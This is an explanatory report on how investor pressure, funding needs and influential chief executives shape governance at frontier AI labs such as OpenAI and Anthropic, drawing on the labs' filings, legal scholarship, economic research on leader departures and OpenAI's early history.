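# Investor pressure and key individuals in the commercial strategy of frontier AI labs

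## Why frontier AI labs depend on investors, and who governs them

Frontier AI labs are companies that develop some of the most capable AI models. They raise very large sums from investors who expect a return. Two of them, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), also give certain people the power to put a public mission ahead of that return. Investors often back such a company because they trust its chief executive to carry out its commercial plans. That trust can make the chief executive very hard to remove, even for a board with full legal authority to do so.

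In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business, and investors had no vote on the dismissal. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the legal scholars Fried and Reiter, 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, the board reversed course and Altman returned. No court or regulator had overruled the directors, who had the authority to dismiss Altman but could not hold the company together without him.

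### Why the labs need outside money

The largest cost is computing power, or "compute", meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. A lab needs compute both to develop a model and to run it each time a customer uses it. The clearest view of these costs comes from Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, or Form S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public, setting out its finances and the risks it sees. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, which it could not yet sell, and $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026).

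Labs also reserve computing capacity years ahead. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, reported that Anthropic had signed leases and other deals requiring it to spend $900 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within twelve months. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, citing Bloomberg, put Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. Four quarters at that rate would bring in about $67 billion, slightly less than the $70 billion due for computing and infrastructure alone.

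Growth could close the gap. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) calculated that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times what it had been a year earlier. But the costs are much more certain than the sales. Tully found that Anthropic could not cancel about 70 per cent of its main computing contracts by value. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, and Kahn noted that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

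OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its position is harder to establish. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally by the stock-news tracker AIStockWire, put OpenAI's signed computing contracts at $730.4 billion, including $250 billion with Microsoft. The tracker counts contracts at their maximum value, which may inflate this rough figure, but its $671.5 billion total for Anthropic is well below the $900 billion Anthropic has disclosed.

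In a July 2026 presentation, OpenAI projected that it would need about $856 billion of computing and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030, and that its revenue would grow from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Even if sales grew that fast, the company would pay out $278 billion more than it took in over the period, and partners would finance much of the construction on top of that. The Financial Times obtained the numbers, and Stan (2026) compared them with earlier ones in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The figures are OpenAI's own projections, drawn up for a computing deal, and had already changed considerably since February, when OpenAI gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion.

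Investors have so far supplied money on a matching scale. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion in investment: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chip maker Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investment group SoftBank. In November, a further round valued the company at $1.25 trillion. That round had reportedly raised $11 billion at first (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026), and the total reached $15 billion within a week (24/7 Wall St., *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026).

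Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed its prospectus, by Mowshowitz's count. Its initial public offering on 19 November was worth $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $79 billion of that went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold shares. Anthropic depends on investors because of what it has promised to buy later, not because it was short of cash before the offering. Tully put its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion before the sale, and its operations generated more cash than they used in the first half of the year.

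### Who decides what

In an ordinary US company, the shareholders own the business but do not run it. They elect the board of directors and vote on a few major matters, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves large deals and decides when to issue new shares. The chief executive manages the company day to day, which usually includes negotiating with investors, hiring senior staff and telling the board how the business is doing. Directors who want to act against a chief executive therefore have to rely partly on that person's own information and relationships.

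Directors owe a *fiduciary duty*, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company or purpose they serve. In an ordinary company, they meet it by pursuing value for the shareholders. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose. *Nonprofit control* means that a nonprofit has the right to choose the directors of a business, which places people who answer to the charitable purpose above those who invested for profit. OpenAI had this structure in 2023, and its nonprofit, since renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the directors of the for-profit company.

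That for-profit company is now a *public benefit corporation*, and so is Anthropic. Directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. This widens what directors may consider but does not change who elects them. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance, and they must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

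Fried and Reiter use the term *mission guardians* for people who do not answer to investors and may put a company's public mission before its profit. OpenAI's nonprofit directors are one example. At Anthropic, the guardians are the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who elect a majority of the board, although a large enough majority of shareholders can abolish the trust. Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, since they gain nothing personally from defending the mission and face steady pressure from founders, investors and staff who hold shares. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much. Because nobody can hold them to account and they bear none of the losses, they may act in ways that hurt both investors and the mission. The evidence for this comes from only two of the three companies the scholars could find, but one of the two is OpenAI.

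Founders can also hold power through *founder voting control*, special voting rights that let them outvote other shareholders even if they own only a small part of the company. Suppose the founders own 10 per cent of a company and each of their shares carries ten votes, while every other share carries one. For every 100 shares, the founders have 100 votes and everyone else has 90, so the founders can win every ballot. Anthropic's founders have a version of this control through a special class of share, and Mowshowitz expects it to let them largely run the company as long as enough of them stay.

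Legal authority of any of these kinds may not hold up under commercial pressure. Anthropic's prospectus identifies who can pause the release of a model, and *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) urges investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

### How investors exert pressure

An investor who dislikes a lab's direction can decline to invest again. This requires no vote or contractual right, and it matters because labs make commitments on the assumption that more money will come. Planned investments can also shrink substantially before any money changes hands. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, but in early 2026 it took a $30 billion stake instead, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). The change left OpenAI with $70 billion to find elsewhere,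 whether or not Nvidia meant it as pressure.

Investors can also pay in instalments and attach conditions to the later ones. A contract can tie payments to sales, a change in the company's legal structure, or a named executive staying in the job. Such conditions constrain a lab more than a general expectation of support does, because the lab knows in advance what it will lose if it doesn't meet them.

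Several of the largest investors also have leverage over the labs because they supply them with computing. When Amazon and Nvidia invested in OpenAI in February 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon and a supply of computing from Nvidia on the same day. Anthropic gets its computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket company. Some of these suppliers sell competing models, and the big cloud companies also distribute the labs' models to their own business customers. A supplier could favour a rival when capacity is scarce or demand better terms when a contract is renewed. But a supplier that weakened a major customer would put its own orders at risk. AIStockWire found that OpenAI accounted for all of the roughly $300 billion in AI computing contracts it counted for the software company Oracle, and for most of Microsoft's total of about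 the same size.

Investors can also influence a lab through its staff. Employees of a private company often hold much of their wealth in shares that they cannot easily sell. In a *tender offer*, one or more investors offer to buy existing shares at a set price, and the money goes to the sellers instead of the company. Investors who believe the company is worth that price only under its present chief executive may withdraw the offer if the board dismisses that person. Every employee who was planning to sell then has a financial reason to want the chief executive back. The prospect of a public listing has a similar effect on staff. Nolan (2026), in *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance*, observed that few employees would want to leave just before they could sell their shares. Once the shares trade freely, as Anthropic's now do, staff no longer need a private buyer,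 and this source of pressure weakens.

Shareholders' formal remedies are voting and suing, and both are limited at these labs. Shareholders cannot vote out directors whom a nonprofit appoints, or outvote founders who hold a majority of the votes. If shareholders sue, the directors of a public benefit corporation can argue that the law required them to weigh other interests. Fried and Reiter add that OpenAI's directors must disregard investors on matters of safety and security.

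Litigation can still wear down the guardians of a company's mission, as it did at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the business in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors with power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states withdrew investments. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and let the Israeli licensee keep selling the ice cream permanently. Unilever owned the company and had its own managers and plenty of money. An investor with a minority stake in a lab would find the same fight much harder, so its more useful threat is to refuse to invest again.

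### What investors think a leader brings

Investors may value a chief executive for raising money, keeping staff or running a business. How well someone does one of these is weak evidence of how well they do the others.

OpenAI's $110 billion round is evidence that Altman can persuade investors to commit large sums on terms the company can accept, though Amazon and Nvidia were also securing a major customer and might have invested under another leader. Keeping staff matters because few people know how to build frontier models and rivals compete to hire them. The employees' threat to quit in 2023 may be evidence that Altman can keep staff, but those who held shares may have supported him out of loyalty, concern for the value of their shares, or both.

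Running a business means turning models into revenue and controlling costs. Anthropic's management has a strong case by this measure, because Tully reports that the number of businesses paying it more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 in the 2026 prospectus. Sales figures can't show how much of that growth is due to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and how much to the models and general demand for AI. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus lists Amodei's reputation among the risks for investors. Altman has said that he is not thrilled at the prospect of leading a listed company, which would have to report quarterly results and disclose much more.

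Investors' belief in a lab's leader affects its cost of capital, whether or not the belief is correct. In February 2026 investors put $110 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, so they bought 110/(730 + 110) of the company, or about 13 per cent. At half that valuation, the same sum would have bought 110/(365 + 110), or about 23 per cent. If part of the valuation rests on confidence in the chief executive, that person's departure makes capital more expensive for the company, even if the successor would do the job equally well.

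Investors must also consider what other investors will do. Even one who privately considers the chief executive replaceable must guess whether others will hold back after a dismissal, because a lab that cannot complete its next funding round is a bad investment whoever runs it. If enough investors expect the rest to withdraw, it makes sense for each of them to withdraw too, much as depositors empty a sound bank when they expect a run on it. Employees make a similar calculation about their shares and whether their colleagues will leave. A board can therefore be right about its chief executive and still face all of these losses. Their severity depends on the lab's finances, since a lab with two years of cash can wait for investors to change their minds in a way that a lab with a large payment due next quarter cannot.

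## What research shows about how investors value a leader

Economists have measured how much companies lose when a leader goes, and legal scholars have explained why boards hesitate to remove one. Most of their work concerns ordinary start-ups and listed companies. Much less research examines how many colleagues follow a departing leader, which may matter more at a frontier AI lab.

### Power without ownership

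Economists long explained power inside a company by ownership. The owner of a machine decides who may use it, and so can bargain with anyone who needs it. *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (Rajan and Zingales, 1998) proposed another source of power called access, the ability to use or work with something the company cannot do without, such as a machine, an idea or a person. An employee with access can specialise until a replacement would be hard to find. The threat to leave then gives the employee bargaining power, even if they own no shares.

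At an AI lab, the chief executive's relationships with investors, chip suppliers and senior researchers are a resource of this kind. These relationships are partly personal, so a board cannot simply transfer them to a successor.

In *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law*, the legal scholars Hamdani and Kastiel (2023) define a "superstar" as a chief executive seen by directors, investors and markets as making a unique contribution to the company's value. They take no position on whether this belief is correct, but argue that it gives the chief executive power. Directors who share it will hesitate to question the leader's strategy or punish misconduct, because they think losing or alienating this person would hurt the company. This applies even to directors who have no ties to the chief executive and care only about shareholders, so appointing more independent directors, the usual remedy for a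 weak board, may change little.

Netflix is one of their examples. In 2013, 73 per cent of the shareholder vote backed a non-binding proposal to separate the roles of chair and chief executive, both held by Reed Hastings. By 2020 shareholders had given majority support to 25 governance proposals, and Netflix had disregarded the results. Hastings owned less than 2 per cent of the company and needed shareholders' votes to stay, but they kept re-electing him. The board gave way only in early 2022, when the share price fell sharply.

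This kind of power can disappear when investors stop believing in the leader, and it protects the leader only up to a certain amount of harm. Hamdani and Kastiel argue that if investors think a chief executive accounts for 5 per cent of the company's value, they will tolerate misconduct that costs less than 5 per cent, but no more. John Schnatter, the founder and public face of the pizza chain Papa John's, lost his position as chief executive and then as chair after a series of damaging remarks, even though he owned almost 30 per cent of the shares. The share price closed 11 per cent higher on the day he resigned as chair.

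A sceptic could say that this theory fits any outcome, because it can take a board's deference as a sign that the chief executive is a superstar and a lack of deference as a sign that investors have lost faith. Hamdani and Kastiel admit that nobody has a clear test for telling a superstar from a chief executive who is simply doing well. They do cite one study with an independent measure. David, Di Giuli and Petit-Romec counted chief executives as superstars if they had won prestigious business awards, and found that shareholders were more likely to side with management at companies run by the winners.

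Some of the cases also have other explanations. Investors in the ride-hailing company Uber heard complaints about the conduct of its founder, Travis Kalanick, from 2014 but did not seriously question his leadership until 2017. The legal scholar Elizabeth Pollman attributes such failures partly to venture capitalists' wish to keep a reputation for being friendly to founders. Langevoort and Sale, also legal scholars, stress that private companies escape the disclosure required of listed ones. The office-rental company WeWork fits their account, since its investors forced out its founder, Adam Neumann, after preparations for a listing exposed his dealings with the company. But a lack of disclosure cannot explain every case, because Netflix was listed throughout its dispute with shareholders.

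In January 2024 a Delaware judge drew on this idea, quoting Hamdani and Kastiel when finding that Elon Musk controlled Tesla for the purposes of his own pay award (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Musk held only about a fifth of the shares. The judge cancelled the award, but that did little to weaken Musk's position. Shareholders ratified the award again, Tesla moved its legal home to Texas, and in 2025 its board offered him a new package (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Superstar CEOs and the Limits of Fiduciary Law*, 2025). Delaware's supreme court restored the original award that December.

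Hamdani and Kastiel expect shareholders to tolerate conduct that hurts people outside the company as long as it does not reduce the company's value much. This is the most troubling part of the theory for an AI lab, because releasing an unsafe model may harm the public long before it harms the lab's investors.

### How funding and founders can push safety aside

Mission guardians are supposed to protect the public in such cases, but Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that legal control is enough. An investor's threat to withhold the next round of funding becomes stronger as the company uses up its cash, and other investors may read a refusal to invest as a warning. The investor can therefore demand an early release as a condition of further funding.

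Weiss illustrates this with a start-up controlled by a guardian who cares only about society's welfare. A safety feature would raise the product's net value to society by 10 but make it less profitable. The company is nearly out of cash, and its investor threatens to let it close unless it releases the product at once, without the feature. Suppose the product is worth 5 to society without the feature and 15 with it. The guardian would otherwise add the feature, but the threat leaves a choice between 5 and nothing, so the guardian releases the less safe version and society gains 10 less than it would have.

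If the product would be harmful without the feature (a value of −5) but beneficial with it (a value of 5), the guardian lets the company close. Society then loses the 5 it would have gained from the finished product. If the product would be harmful even with the feature, the threat makes no difference, because the guardian would never release it.

A guardian can therefore give in to the threat without being corrupt or insincere. Only one who put safety above every other benefit would be immune, and Weiss thinks such a person would also make bad decisions for society.

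However, the guardian's position depends on the company's alternatives. Weiss assumes a company that has only one investor and cannot wait. A lab with several willing investors or a large cash reserve could finish the safety feature first. Weiss also assumes the investor will carry out the threat, although an investor who forces a company to close loses whatever they have already put in. A guardian who suspects a bluff may do better to refuse the demand.

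Founders can make much the same threat by offering to leave. Weiss notes that venture capitalists often choose a start-up for its founders and may see little value in the company without them. Founders also tend to know the technology better than any outside director, so a guardian may have to rely on a founder's judgement of the risk in dispute.

Some AI founders have turned this leverage into contract terms. The law firm Goodwin, in *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), describes financings in which holders of common stock, the class that founders and staff usually own, have obtained vetoes. Goodwin calls these vetoes historically atypical. Some of the same deals also narrow the investors' vetoes. Investors may, for example, be able to block a sale only if it would return less than a set multiple of their money. Goodwin's account covers only certain AI deals and doesn't count them, so it shows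 that sought-after founders can get these terms but not how many do.

### What investors look for

The largest survey of the subject supports the idea that investors choose companies largely for their people. In *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2020) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. When choosing investments, 95 per cent of the firms considered the management team an important factor, and 47 per cent considered it the most important. About 37 per cent ranked some aspect of the business first, such as the product, the market or the business model. The investors also attributed the eventual success or failure of their investments more to the team than to the business.

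The gap between 47 and 37 per cent is fairly modest, and the answers varied by industry and company age, with investors in young companies more likely to put the team first than investors in mature ones. Surveys like this can also mislead, because people do not always know why they made a decision. A venture capitalist looking back on a success may naturally credit the founders they chose, and find it hard to separate the founders' ability from a good product that arrived at the right time.

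*Attracting Early Stage Investors*, by Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, avoids this difficulty by observing investors' behaviour in an experiment run with AngelList, an online platform that introduces start-ups to investors. AngelList sent nearly 17,000 emails about 21 start-ups to roughly 4,500 active investors. An email could include facts about the founders' backgrounds, the company's progress and its existing investors. AngelList showed or hid each kind of fact at random, so different investors saw different descriptions of the same company.

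Bernstein and colleagues found that investors clicked through to a start-up's profile about 16 per cent of the time, and that facts about the founders raised that rate by about two percentage points. Information about the company's progress or its existing backers made no clear difference to the average investor, though the least experienced investors responded to all three kinds of information.

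Founders' credentials might attract investors because good people tend to choose good ideas, or because they are better at carrying ideas out. Investors with expertise in the start-up's field can judge the idea for themselves, yet they responded to the team as strongly as other investors did. In a summary from Stanford Graduate School of Business, Bernstein took this to mean that investors care about the ability to execute.

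Random assignment makes this good evidence that facts about founders cause investor interest. But a click commits an investor to very little, and the start-ups were at an early stage, when investors had little else to judge them by. The experiment is much weaker evidence about decisions to put billions of dollars into a company with products, customers and years of accounts. Both the survey and the experiment also dealt with teams, and an investor who values a strong team may not worry much about losing one member, even the chief executive.

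### What happens when leaders leave

Investors may also be wrong about how much people matter. In *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?*, Kaplan, Sensoy and Stromberg (2009) followed 50 venture-backed companies from an early business plan to their initial public offering, and then as listed companies. Their lines of business stayed very stable, while many of their managers changed. Turnover was higher at companies with assets that could survive a change of staff, such as patents or equipment. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that investors should give somewhat more weight to the business (the horse) and less to the management (the jockey). They found a similar pattern among companies that went public in 2004, with and without venture backing.

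The sample includes only companies that succeeded well enough to list their shares, so it leaves out any that collapsed after losing their founder or failed because they kept a poor founder too long. Managers may also be very important even in companies that replace them, since a board may replace a founder because it has found someone better. Still, the study shows that many companies can reach the stock market and continue in the same business under new leaders.

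Boards often dismiss chief executives when a company is already in trouble, so poor results after a departure may have the same cause as the departure. Researchers can learn more about what a leader contributes from sudden deaths, which usually have nothing to do with how the company is doing.

In *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, Becker and Hvide studied the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs in Norway. Their data covered 73,000 companies founded between 1999 and 2015, and they defined an entrepreneur as anyone who held at least 10 per cent of a company at its founding, according to Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* The losses were large and lasting. Small start-ups became more likely to close, and sales at larger ones fell by about 60 per cent on average. Companies more than eight years old also suffered a major setback.

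Becker and Hvide concluded that the entrepreneur's particular qualities explained the losses better than the disruption that any abrupt change of leader might cause. In an earlier version of the research, *Do entrepreneurs matter*, they noted that if much of a company's value lies in one person, the company cannot offer that value to outside investors as security, because the person may leave or die. The companies that depend most on one person may therefore find it hardest to raise money.

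Investors can see dependence on a leader as a risk and still rush to back a star founder. This dependence makes an investment riskier at any given level of expected success, but investors will accept the risk if they think the leader raises expected success by enough. They may then try to tie the leader to the company.

Nguyen and Nielsen (2014), in *What death can tell*, measured investors' expectations rather than later performance by looking at how listed companies' share prices moved when a top executive died suddenly. HKUST (2017) explains that the movement reflects what investors expected the executive to contribute, after pay, compared with the likely replacement. The price falls if investors expected the successor to be worse value for money and rises if they expected an improvement.

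An executive who is paid the full value of their extra ability is worth no more to shareholders than an average executive on average pay. In *What Death Can Tell*, Nguyen and Nielsen estimated that chief executives keep about 65 per cent of the extra value they create, and top executives in general about 71 per cent. Suppose a chief executive's death takes $35 million off a company's market value. By these estimates, the executive was creating $100 million more than a replacement would and keeping $65 million of it, so the fall in market value would reflect only about a third of their contribution.

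Investors sometimes expect to benefit when a chief executive leaves suddenly. In the research that Hamdani and Kastiel review, shareholders made large gains on average when the departing chief executive was older, long-serving and entrenched. Sudden losses did more damage when the chief executive was young and new to the job, at growing family-controlled companies, and in industries that depend heavily on skilled staff.

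### Why the findings differ, and what they mean for AI labs

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing companies at different stages. A new company may consist of little more than its founders and their plan. Later it acquires products, patents, customers and managers who can run it without the founders. Hamdani and Kastiel cite research by Hendricks and Howell that found founder-led companies are worth more than others at first but lose this advantage as they grow. This fits investors' enthusiasm for founders on AngelList and the high turnover of managers at companies that later went public.

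The Norwegian deaths fit this pattern less well, because companies more than eight years old also had losses. But those companies were not preparing for a stock-market listing and probably had fewer people ready to take over. How a founder leaves also matters. A venture-backed board can spend months looking for a successor and ask the founder to stay on as an adviser, which is not possible when the founder dies.

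Unlike most start-ups, the leading AI labs have large revenues, working models and long contracts for computing, which remain when a chief executive leaves. Evidence from listed companies therefore suggests that a lab could survive a well-planned succession. But labs also rely on a small number of highly skilled researchers, and investors tend to react badly when a company in that kind of industry suddenly loses its leader. Because labs depend on new investment, such a reaction could hurt them more than it would hurt a mature company funded by its sales.

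None of the studies covers a company whose directors may put a public mission ahead of profit, or a board that dismisses a leader whom rivals are eager to hire. The second gap is particularly important because studies of executives' deaths may greatly understate how much a company loses by dismissing such a leader, who could start a competing company or recruit colleagues to it.

*Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?*, by Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues, reports another experiment on AngelList. Job seekers showed significantly more interest in the same start-up when they learned that it had a top-tier investor, but news that it had recently raised money had no effect. The result suggests that people choose where to work partly by looking at who else has committed to the company. Employees deciding whether to stay after a leader's dismissal would have good reason to do the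 same, although the experiment tested the names of investors rather than chief executives, and its subjects had not yet joined the company.

### What a dismissal costs when staff may follow

In a hypothetical example, a company is worth 80 with its present leader, 60 if the leader goes but the staff stay, and 10 if the staff leave too. A board considering dismissing the leader therefore has to estimate the chance that the staff will leave.

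If that chance is 10 per cent, the company's expected value after the dismissal is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10, or 55, so the dismissal costs 25. If the chance is 90 per cent, the expected value is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 10, or 15, and the dismissal costs 65. In general, the dismissal costs 20 + 50*p*, where *p* is the probability of an exodus. The company loses 20 by replacing the leader even if everyone else stays, and the risk of an exodus adds 50*p*.

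| Chance of an exodus | Expected value after dismissal | Total cost | Cost of replacing the leader | Cost of the feared exodus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| 50% | 35 | 45 | 20 | 25 |
| 90% | 15 | 65 | 20 | 45 |

The leader's ability is the same in every row, but at a 90 per cent chance of an exodus, more than two-thirds of the value lost by dismissing the leader comes from the expectation that staff will leave. An observer who saw the company's value drop from 80 to 15 might conclude that the leader accounted for about four-fifths of the original value, when the leader's own contribution was a quarter.

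The same expectation protects a leader from discipline. Suppose the board believes that keeping this leader will eventually cost the company 40, perhaps through a scandal or a dangerous product. Dismissal is worthwhile only if it costs less than 40, which means the chance of an exodus must be below 40 per cent. Above that, a board that cares about the company's value will keep a leader it believes to be harmful. Mission guardians may accept a larger financial loss, but they must also consider whether a company worth 10 could still pursue its mission, and whether its former staff would do the same work for a rival with fewer safeguards.

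Expecting an exodus can also cause one. Suppose a company is worth 60 if all its employees stay and 10 if they all leave. Each employee owns shares and has an outside offer as attractive as keeping those shares if the company were worth 35. If all the employees see a 10 per cent chance of an exodus, they expect the company to be worth 55, so they stay and it is worth 60. If they all see a 90 per cent chance, they expect it to be worth 15, so they take their outside offers and it is worth 10.

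With these numbers, employees leave once they put the chance of an exodus above 50 per cent. A rival can lower that threshold by improving its offer. If the offer is as good as holding the shares in a company worth 50, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. A public letter like the one most of OpenAI's staff signed in November 2023 can shift expectations quickly, because it shows employees what their colleagues intend to do.

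Real employees differ, and many care about things other than money. According to Fried and Reiter, the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) calls employees paid in shares "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than the social mission. Others may stay because they are loyal to the mission, or leave regardless of what their colleagues do.

Some employees may also follow a leader because they do better work under that person. In that case, part of the 50 that the company loses in an exodus reflects the leader's real ability to attract and organise talented people, and not only expectations. Employees who would leave even if they were certain that their colleagues were staying are following the leader, while the others are leaving because they expect their colleagues to leave.

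A board can try to change what staff expect. In the example, reducing the chance of an exodus from 90 to 10 per cent is worth 40, so the board could justify spending up to that amount on retention payments, a credible successor or early commitments from investors. But most of these measures require talking to people before the dismissal. If the board asks employees and investors whether they would stay, the chief executive is likely to hear of it and can start asking them to leave. If it keeps the plan secret, it has to act without knowing which row of the table applies.

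## OpenAI from charity to Microsoft's partner, 2015 to mid-2023

OpenAI began as a charity whose founders expected donors to pay for its research. By 2019 they had concluded that donors would never give enough, and Elon Musk, one of the founders, had left after a dispute over control. The remaining founders had created a company that people could invest in without gaining any say over who ran it.

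### Why donations were not enough

In November 2015 Altman sent Musk a plan for a nonprofit AI lab whose board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably work better, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. The founders chose a nonprofit anyway and announced it that December.

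Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought that figure would sound hopeless, so he urged them to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not give. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, or roughly $135 million in total.

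Discounted computing helped OpenAI at first. Amazon supplied $50 million of computing for $10 million, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. In August 2016 Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a better offer from Microsoft, a donation of computing worth $50 million over three years. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that the company had offered the discount hoping for a marketing benefit, Piedmont Exedra reported.

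In the summer of 2017 OpenAI was training a system to play the video game Dota 2, and such favours no longer met its needs. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told the other founders that 95 per cent of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. He wanted to expand from 600 specialised chips to 5,000, and estimated that one of Google's research groups had about 100,000. The purchase would cost about $12 million, but Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially every year. He thought the hardware for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, would cost up to $10 billion. That is more than seventy times what the nonprofit raised from donors.

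Suppliers would not cover the shortfall. Musk asked Nadella for 10,000 servers for the Dota project, but a Microsoft executive calculated the cost and judged that it made the request "a non-starter". OpenAI then turned to Google.

Brockman reported in January 2018 that the wealthy people he had approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. By Brockman's account, Musk complained that he had not expected to provide 70 per cent of the cash, and predicted that the $10 billion figure would scare donors away. Altman said publicly in October 2019 that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019).

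### The 2017 dispute over control

By July 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever had agreed that a nonprofit might no longer be the right form for OpenAI. In August OpenAI's system beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota, and Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

During the six weeks of talks that followed, Musk wanted 50 to 60 per cent of the shares, the post of chief executive and the right to appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats between them. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members, leaving him with about a quarter of the votes. In mid-September he had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation for the purpose.

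Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting Musk's terms, but on 20 September they wrote to him that the terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an AGI dictatorship. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

In the same letter, Brockman and Sutskever disagreed with Musk, who had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They thought the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. The staff's threat to leave in November 2023 suggests that Musk had the better argument. Brockman and Sutskever also asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, and complained that his stated reasons kept changing.

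Musk next proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, but the team did not want to work there. He left the board in February 2018. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, had covered salaries and running costs while Musk withheld money during the talks.

Musk and OpenAI gave different accounts of these events when his lawsuit went to trial in 2026. Musk testified that he had given about $38 million and that Altman had tried to "steal the charity". He acknowledged that he had sought a majority stake and four of seven board seats, but said that new shareholders would have diluted his holding, as happened at Tesla. OpenAI replied that he had never given an assurance that he would give up his board majority (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*). Sutskever testified that Musk did not object to a for-profit company but insisted on controlling it.

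The September 2017 emails partly support both men. Musk did write at the time that his control would shrink, but the plan depended on his good faith, because it required the board to grow and he would have controlled the board.

Musk's lawyers also used Brockman's private journal to argue that the other founders had hidden their plans from him. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" and that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" by converting it without Musk. The lawyers pressed him in court about another entry, in which he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), Brockman testified that his stake was by then worth almost $30 billion.

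In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI printed longer extracts from the journal and gave a different explanation. It said Musk had demanded that Brockman and Sutskever commit to the nonprofit, and Brockman was worrying that it would be a lie to agree and then start a for-profit company a few months later. They never agreed. This explanation fits the text around the quotations, though OpenAI chose the extracts and was defending itself in court. The journal still shows that Brockman wanted a for-profit company without Musk, expected a fight over it and was thinking about money. Musk lost the case in May 2026, as Ruwitch (2026) reported.

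### How the 2019 structure worked

After Musk left, Altman looked for investors. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla put in $50 million, twice his largest previous initial investment in a company, and sent his backers a letter apologizing for a deal he knew looked foolhardy. Khosla is the source of this account in *OpenAI’s original VC bet* (Lazarus, 2026).

OpenAI announced its new structure in March 2019. *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) described a nonprofit board of eight members, three of whom (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) worked for the company. The board controlled a new for-profit subsidiary, which employed most of the staff. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary as its *general partner*. Investors and employees joined as *limited partners*, who share in profits but do not manage the business.

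Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary at any one time. When the mission and the partners' interests might conflict, such as over a payout, only directors without a stake could vote. Every investor and employee also signed an agreement that the company's duty to its charter, a statement of principles, came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

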